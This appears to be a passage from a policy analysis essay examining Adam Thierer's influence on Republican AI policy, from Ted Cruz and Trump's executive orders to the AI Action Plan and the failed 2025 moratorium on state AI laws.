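Cruz does not name Thierer in his committee statements of 2023, 2024 and September 2025, or in his op-ed for the SANDBOX Act, and no known statement from his staff credits Thierer. In the R Street Institute's *With Ted Cruz poised to take over Commerce committee*, Thierer praises Cruz as "one of the most forceful voices in Congress" for a lighter approach to AI.

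Cruz's views may have sources other than Thierer. *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI*, a Houston Chronicle article in Government Technology, quotes Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who says Cruz's priority is that "we have to beat China". It also points to Peter Thiel, the libertarian technology investor, who gave more than $250,000 to Cruz's 2009 campaign for Texas attorney general and $1 million in 2012 to a group supporting his Senate run. Thiel has said that governments could use AI regulation to gain totalitarian power, and Thierer makes a similar argument about global controls. The donations are old, though, and Cruz's resemblance to Thiel or Thierer does not prove that either man influenced him. Cruz declined to be interviewed for the article.

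Cruz also supports restricting a whole class of products in advance, which is hard to reconcile with permissionless innovation. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, his Kids Off Social Media Act would ban accounts for children under 13 and stop platforms from using algorithms to promote content to anyone under 17.

### From the Republican platform to Vance's Paris speech

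At an Iowa rally in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel Biden's executive order and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American ..." (The Washington Times, 2024). In their July 2024 platform, Republicans repeated the promise to cancel the order, arguing that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". They offered AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead (Fortune, 2024). Thierer also thought the order hindered innovation, but he objected mainly to its legal basis and the burden it put on developers. In November 2024 he told The Washington Times that he expected Trump to repeal the order. He was predicting the new administration's policy from outside it, and said it was unclear what Trump's team thought about open-source AI or state laws.

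The bipartisan House task force on AI published its report in December 2024. Its chairman, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, shared Thierer's view that regulation should address what AI systems do rather than how developers build them. Both men published articles making this argument in June 2023, and the R Street Institute later cited the two together, so it is hard to say who influenced whom. The task force wanted the United States to lead in the "responsible design, development, and deployment of AI", while Thierer had been sceptical of government efforts to legislate "responsible AI". He also wanted Congress to act on preemption, whereas the task force recommended studying it.

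Trump repealed Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 and signed a replacement three days later. The new order told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one and suspend whatever conflicted with the new policy. Fortune (2025) reported that it also called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Within a month, the Labor Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had taken AI guidance off their websites.

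In February, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also said that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents", the capture argument that Chilson and Thierer had made in 2023 and Cruz in 2024. R Street called AI opportunity the centrepiece of the speech, and Thierer had used similar wording eight months before, when he urged Congress to adopt an "AI Opportunity Agenda". Thierer did not claim the theme as his own. In *Adam Thierer on the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a podcast that April (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2025), he credited Bill Clinton and Al Gore with using it well in the 1990s and said later presidents had used it too. He also said of the administration's plans that "everything's still very much up in the air", which suggests he had no inside knowledge of them.

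### R Street's comments and the AI Action Plan

The administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, and Thierer signed R Street's reply in March 2025. The White House released the plan in July. Summaries by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and by Time, along with the headings in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, show several overlaps:

| Subject | R Street's comments, March 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
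|---|---|---|
| Existing federal rules | Review them and remove obstacles to AI | OMB to lead an effort to "identify, revise, or repeal" rules that needlessly hinder AI |
| State laws | Work with Congress on preemption, or consider a learning period moratorium | Limit AI-related federal funding to states with burdensome laws |
| Open-source AI | Avoid restricting it | Encourage it |
| Infrastructure | Speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines | Build American AI infrastructure |

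None of these overlaps is distinctive enough to identify R Street as the source. R Street took its call for a review of federal rules partly from another group, the Special Competitive Studies Project. R Street noted that the Biden administration had also supported open-source AI. The plan relied on funding to address state laws, while Thierer wanted legislation.

The number of comments makes it harder to tell whether Thierer's filing influenced the plan. NITRD, the federal office that helped collect them, published 10,068. Thierer said on the podcast that the main themes of his filing appeared in many others. With that many submissions, almost any plan that favoured deregulation would have closely matched some of them.

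The lack of any acknowledgement is also weak evidence against influence. R Street's filing ended with a notice allowing the government to reuse its contents "without attribution", so officials could have borrowed from it without crediting it. Thierer's co-author Dean Ball could also have brought Thierer's arguments into the drafting, though Ball had views of his own.

IAPP lists three executive orders that came with the plan, and one of them, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", clearly departs from Thierer's position. Trump said the government would deal only with AI that pursued "truth, fairness, and strict impartiality". R Street's comments had asked for a strong defence of the First Amendment and warned that officials might "weaponize" algorithmic systems against particular groups. The order applies only to what the government buys and is not a licensing scheme, but it still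 has officials judging whether a model's answers are acceptable. On the podcast, Thierer also said he wanted more digital trade and more engagement with allies, and he saw "a real tension" between those goals and Trump's turn away from globalisation.

### Other explanations

The administration most often explains its AI policy as a way to compete with China. Axios (2025) described the plan as focused on beating China, and Cruz says much the same in nearly every speech. But a government can want to beat China without deregulating, so Republicans also needed a reason to think that fewer rules would help. Kraus points out that the CHIPS Act, a complicated law that few people would call deregulation, made the United States more competitive in AI.

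One shared argument draws on the story of the 1990s internet, which Thierer has probably told as often as anybody. The story is not unique to him, since it rests on a public document from a Democratic White House and many Republicans use it. In *Senator Wicker Helping Maintain America's AI Edge*, published by Senator Wicker's office, the Mississippi Republican calls for a "light touch" that mirrors how the government treated the internet. Solon makes the same comparison in *Democrats Will Strangle AI with Woke Rules*, published in the New York Post.

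Trump's coalition explains the parts of the policy that Thierer's work does not, such as the emphasis on censorship and "woke AI". The Washington Times named Elon Musk, then a close adviser to Trump, as a force behind the shift. Musk complicates this explanation, because he had told Cruz there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of machines taking over within ten years. Conservatives also disagreed about regulation. According to the Lexington Institute's *AI Values Take Center Stage in Senate Hearing, Sen. Cruz Announcement*, 33 conservative intellectuals published a manifesto in January 2025 calling for extensive regulation of AI, and Thierer wrote a long rebuttal. The administration did not take up this conservative case for regulation. Thierer's side won that argument, though the administration had repealed Biden's order before the manifesto appeared.

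By 2026 the administration was less consistent. In June Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit their most advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Liu (2026) notes in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* that the scheme is voluntary and that the order forbids mandatory licensing. Thierer could accept most of that, but that month the Commerce Department also forced two Anthropic models off the market.

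Trump's statements that autumn were just as mixed. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters, as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Trump would accept guardrails if America stayed ahead, while Thierer would ask whether anyone had shown serious harm and whether a narrower remedy would be enough.

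## The attempt to block state AI laws

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, and the Senate removed the measure from the bill six weeks later. Thierer had proposed something similar in May 2024. Because his proposal and the bill both have dates and fixed wording, comparing them is the closest test of whether his writing led directly to a federal policy.

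### The post of May 2024

Thierer published his proposal twelve days after Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed the first comprehensive state AI law. The law requires developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination by algorithms. Polis, a Democrat, signed it but said he worried that such laws would create a patchwork of state rules. California was then considering SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful "frontier" models and set up a body to administer the rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

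Thierer wanted a learning period in which Congress would create no general-purpose AI agency, allow no new licensing, rule out "open-ended algorithmic liability", and override state and local rules that obstruct a national market. He argued that this would give small firms and open-source developers room to grow and policymakers time to find out which problems needed new rules. Existing law would still apply. He would have left education, insurance and law enforcement to the states, but admitted that the line between federal and state authority would be hard to draw because AI affects almost every field.

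Thierer offered two precedents for his moratorium. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states and cities from imposing "multiple and discriminatory" taxes on electronic commerce. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 restrained federal regulators from burdening commercial human spaceflight. His moratorium would have restrained federal regulators as well as states and cities. He did not say how long it should last, but his precedents suggest such pauses tend to be long. Congress made the tax ban permanent in 2016, and the limits on spaceflight rules run until 2028.

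### What the House bill said

The moratorium appeared in Section 43201 of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 budget bill. According to AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), the section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with AI. A later subsection barred states and localities from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI in interstate commerce.

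| | Thierer's post, May 2024 | Section 43201, as the House passed it |
|---|---|---|
| New AI agency | Block any general-purpose one | No limit on Congress |
| Licensing | No new schemes | States could not enforce AI licensing; no limit on Congress |
| Liability | No "open-ended" liability for algorithms | States could not enforce civil liability aimed specifically at AI |
| State and local rules | Preempt those that obstruct a national market | Suspend those that regulate AI, whether old or new |
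| Exceptions | Education, insurance, law enforcement | Laws that ease AI adoption; general laws that treat AI like comparable systems; provisions with criminal penalties |
| Length | Not stated | Ten years |

The bill left out the federal half of Thierer's plan. Under Section 43201, Congress could still have created a licensing agency immediately. Thierer had argued for a learning period on the grounds that nobody yet knew enough to regulate AI well, and that reasoning applies to Congress as much as to states such as Colorado.

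The bill would also have suspended state laws already on the books. Thierer had written about a moratorium on "new" regulations, without saying whether that included Colorado's law, which had been signed but had not taken effect. *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (Cantwell, 2025), by the Democratic staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, lists what the bill would affect, including bans on rent-setting algorithms, the right to sue over sexually explicit deepfakes, and parts of the privacy laws in 17 states that let consumers opt out of automated profiling. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed the moratorium, but her staff marked the doubtful cases, saying only that the bill "could" preempt Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from imitations of their voices.

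Which state laws would survive depended largely on the exception for general laws. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, explained that a state privacy law would survive, but an amendment that required only companies using AI to assess the technology's impact might not. They advised a state worried about AI discrimination in lending to write a law covering "all automated decision-making systems". The bill would probably have blocked that law too, because it protected automated decision systems by name and defined them broadly enough to cover ordinary statistical scoring. Its exception applied only if comparable systems outside the protected categories faced the same requirement. A state would have been safer with a rule against lending discrimination, whether a person or a program made the decision.

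### From the committee to the Senate floor

On 3 April 2025, Thierer proposed a moratorium on state AI laws to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which later produced the bill. A working group of the committee had asked for comments on how state AI laws were affecting American leadership. In his response, *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025), he said Congress should ideally preempt state rules outright. If members could not agree on how far preemption should go, he wrote, a moratorium offered "a way out of this predicament". He wanted it to block at least state rules on frontier models, and he asked Congress to consider blocking discrimination laws like Colorado's too.

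The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, needed little persuading that state rules were a problem. Thierer's comments quote Guthrie as saying in March that America should not "regulate like Europe or California regulates". Thierer may have contributed the mechanism for blocking them.

On 8 May Ted Cruz asked witnesses at a Senate hearing whether they would support a moratorium. The House committee released its text three days later, according to Tech Policy Press' tracker, *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025). Republicans had put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. The Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions with no real budgetary purpose from such bills.

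At the committee's drafting session, the Democrat Frank Pallone tried and failed to remove the moratorium. Jay Obernolte, who had led the House AI task force, defended its place in a budget bill. DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) reports that he said the purpose was to spend $500 million on federal computer systems and called the moratorium "a necessary term and condition" of that spending. The second claim is hard to believe, since the Commerce Department can replace its software whether or not Colorado regulates hiring tools.

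Before the floor vote, the committee added the exception for criminal penalties and limited the ban to AI in interstate commerce. According to a spokesperson cited in IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, consumer protection groups had been consulted. The House passed the whole budget bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. Members were voting mainly on taxes and spending, so the result is weak evidence of how many of them wanted the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known the provision was there.

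In June Cruz's committee replaced the flat ban with a condition on federal money. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) reported that states would have to pause their AI rules to qualify for a new $500 million in the main federal broadband programme. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), which campaigns for AI safeguards, noted that this version dropped the exception for criminal liability. The Senate parliamentarian ruled on 21 June that the provision could stay in the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that the two senators still disagreed on 30 June. Cantwell said the latest wording could put the programme's entire $42.45 billion at risk for states that refused the pause, and Cruz denied it.

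Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would have cut the moratorium to five years and added exemptions. According to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, the compromise collapsed after Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and others complained to Blackburn's office. Blackburn and Cantwell moved to strike the provision, and on 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because most supporters evidently voted with the winning side once they saw that they would lose.

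### Whose idea was it?

Several writers credited Thierer while Congress was still considering the bill. The journalist Gideon Lichfield wrote in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025) that Thierer had "first floated" the idea of a learning period for AI. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, carried *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025), which called him a "policy guru" and said he had proposed the concept. These accounts are good evidence that he published the idea before Congress took it up, but neither describes how it reached the bill's drafters.

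In the R Street Institute press extract *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, Thierer says he floated the idea of a moratorium in 2024 but did not write any of the language before Congress. This is probably true, because policy analysts usually have more reason to exaggerate their influence than to hide it. His account also fits the bill's text, which contains neither his phrase "learning period" nor the limits he proposed on federal regulators.

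The House version was closer to Thierer's original than Lichfield thought. Lichfield read the original as dealing only with rules on AI developers, which made the House version seem much broader. But Colorado's law, one of the two that prompted the post, also binds companies that use AI, and by April 2025 Thierer was naming such laws as targets. He then praised the House version as "an ambitious approach", though he would have had reason to object if his own plan had been narrower.

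Obernolte later explained the moratorium differently. In Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026), he called it "a messaging amendment" that its backers never expected to get out of committee. He said they wanted to show that the federal government should "go first" and decide which matters belonged to the states. Having lost the vote, he had an obvious reason to say he never expected to win it, and this account does not match what he told the committee about computer systems. But he also said during the drafting session that he hoped the moratorium would not last the full ten years. If he meant it to make Congress legislate, he wanted something different from Thierer, who proposed a pause in which Congress would hold back too.

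Other critics blamed Cruz. Sanders and Schneier (2025) wrote in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* that he had dropped the moratorium into the budget debate like a "ticking time bomb". That description fits the Senate version better than the original, which came from the House committee, though Cruz had publicly raised the subject days before.

The technology industry wanted the same result. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association supported the moratorium, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told Cruz that a single federal framework "sounds great to me". *Cruz, Obernolte Have Accepted Major Donations from Big Tech* (2025), by the campaign group Accountable.US, reports that Cruz had received $78,450 and Obernolte more than $66,000 from the industry's companies, executives and trade groups over their careers in Congress. These sums are small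 for a senator who has run several national and statewide campaigns, and they exclude any independent spending by the industry.

Much larger sums came in August 2025, when, according to Woolf, backers including Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz pledged $200 million to two political committees that would target politicians sceptical of AI. The pledges came too late to influence a bill written in May, but they show how much the companies cared about the issue. Industry demand also explains the bill's one-sided design better than Thierer's post does. A company facing dozens of state laws gains most from blocking those laws, and it has less need to block federal ones under a friendly administration.

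### Why conservatives rebelled

Blackburn first objected on behalf of musicians, telling a May 2025 hearing that Tennessee needed the protections of its ELVIS Act, passed the year before, until Congress passed its own. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025), when she abandoned the compromise she warned that it could weaken protections for children, creators and conservative groups. She wanted Congress to pass a children's online safety law and a national privacy law before it stopped the states from acting.

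State Republicans objected to losing laws they had just passed. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, heard about the moratorium after her legislature had finished its session, and it would not meet again for two years. She told Woolf that she wanted Texas to keep its "light touch", but not to "beta-test on our kids". Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders, praising Trump's goal of AI dominance but refusing to support a provision that took away "states' powers to protect our citizens". A coalition of 40 state attorneys general also opposed the moratorium.

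Others distrusted the companies. Bannon told the Wall Street Journal, "You just can't let these tech bros not have any regulations for a decade." Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was among the first senators to call for killing the provision. *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers* (Cochrane, 2025), a Fox News op-ed, made the case against it to a conservative audience. Some evangelicals objected that people made in God's image should not build something to surpass themselves, a concern that Thierer's arguments about compliance costs do not address.

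Opponents also thought voters agreed with them. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Woolf that roughly 70 percent of people in both parties were "not excited" about AI. An op-ed in The Hill cited its authors' own polling to say that voters "overwhelmingly" wanted every level of government involved. Both claims come from advocates, and Beall's figure doesn't show who people think should regulate AI.

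In his May 2025 testimony (*Adam Thierer Testimony*), Thierer answered the complaint about states' rights by saying the moratorium would protect interstate commerce, which the Constitution puts under Congress's control. He quoted Democrats who shared his worry, including Polis, who had by then endorsed a federal moratorium on laws like the one he had signed. Thierer also said states could still pass "technology-neutral" rules and enforce their existing laws.

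Frazier and Thierer compared the moratorium to federal laws that stop states from regulating airline routes, trucking, banks and medical devices. The comparisons to banks and medical devices weaken their argument, because Congress kept detailed federal rules in those areas when it overrode state ones. Medical devices often need a federal agency's approval before sale, a system Thierer opposes for AI. Their better precedent is the Internet Tax Freedom Act, in which Congress blocked certain state taxes without adding federal ones. Unlike that act, however, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing protections that people already relied on.

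The argument from existing law also did not address Blackburn's point. Tennessee would have had little reason to pass the ELVIS Act if existing law had already protected a singer's voice from imitation by AI.

### Preemption after the defeat

Republicans tried again that autumn. In *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, Quinlan (2025) reported in November that they were circulating new language and hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. That attempt also failed.

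Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that told officials to identify state AI laws that placed too heavy a burden on developers. According to Route Fifty, the order exempted state laws on child safety, data centres and the government's own purchases of AI. Child safety had been one of the conservatives' main concerns, so that exemption seems to be a response to the defeat in Congress in July.

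However, an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the states kept legislating. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that they were regulating AI more than before. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal move to preempt state AI laws since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

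In March 2026 the White House proposed a national framework under which Congress would preempt state AI laws, and Blackburn drafted a rival bill. One possible compromise was to pass online safety bills in exchange for preemption. Thierer rejected that in June, consistent with his view that such bills put new burdens on speech and innovation. But Blackburn had made protections of that kind her condition for overriding the states, and without them preemption seems unlikely to get the votes it still lacks.

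Obernolte instead sought Democratic support. That month he released a draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had opposed the 2025 moratorium. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would preempt state laws for three years instead of ten. The first part of Obernolte and Trahan (2026), *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, covered federal governance of frontier models, so preemption would now come with federal rules. One safety group still complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

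In July Obernolte introduced part of that draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would set uniform national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary with the developer's size. The bill is meant to avoid a patchwork of state laws, which is also Thierer's aim. But he and Neil Chilson opposed compulsory audits in 2023, and a learning period would have delayed this kind of federal rule.

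Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. Londoño wrote that members of the new Congress had shown an appetite for "heavy-handed" AI regulation, which Trump could veto. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but thinks the new majority could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.
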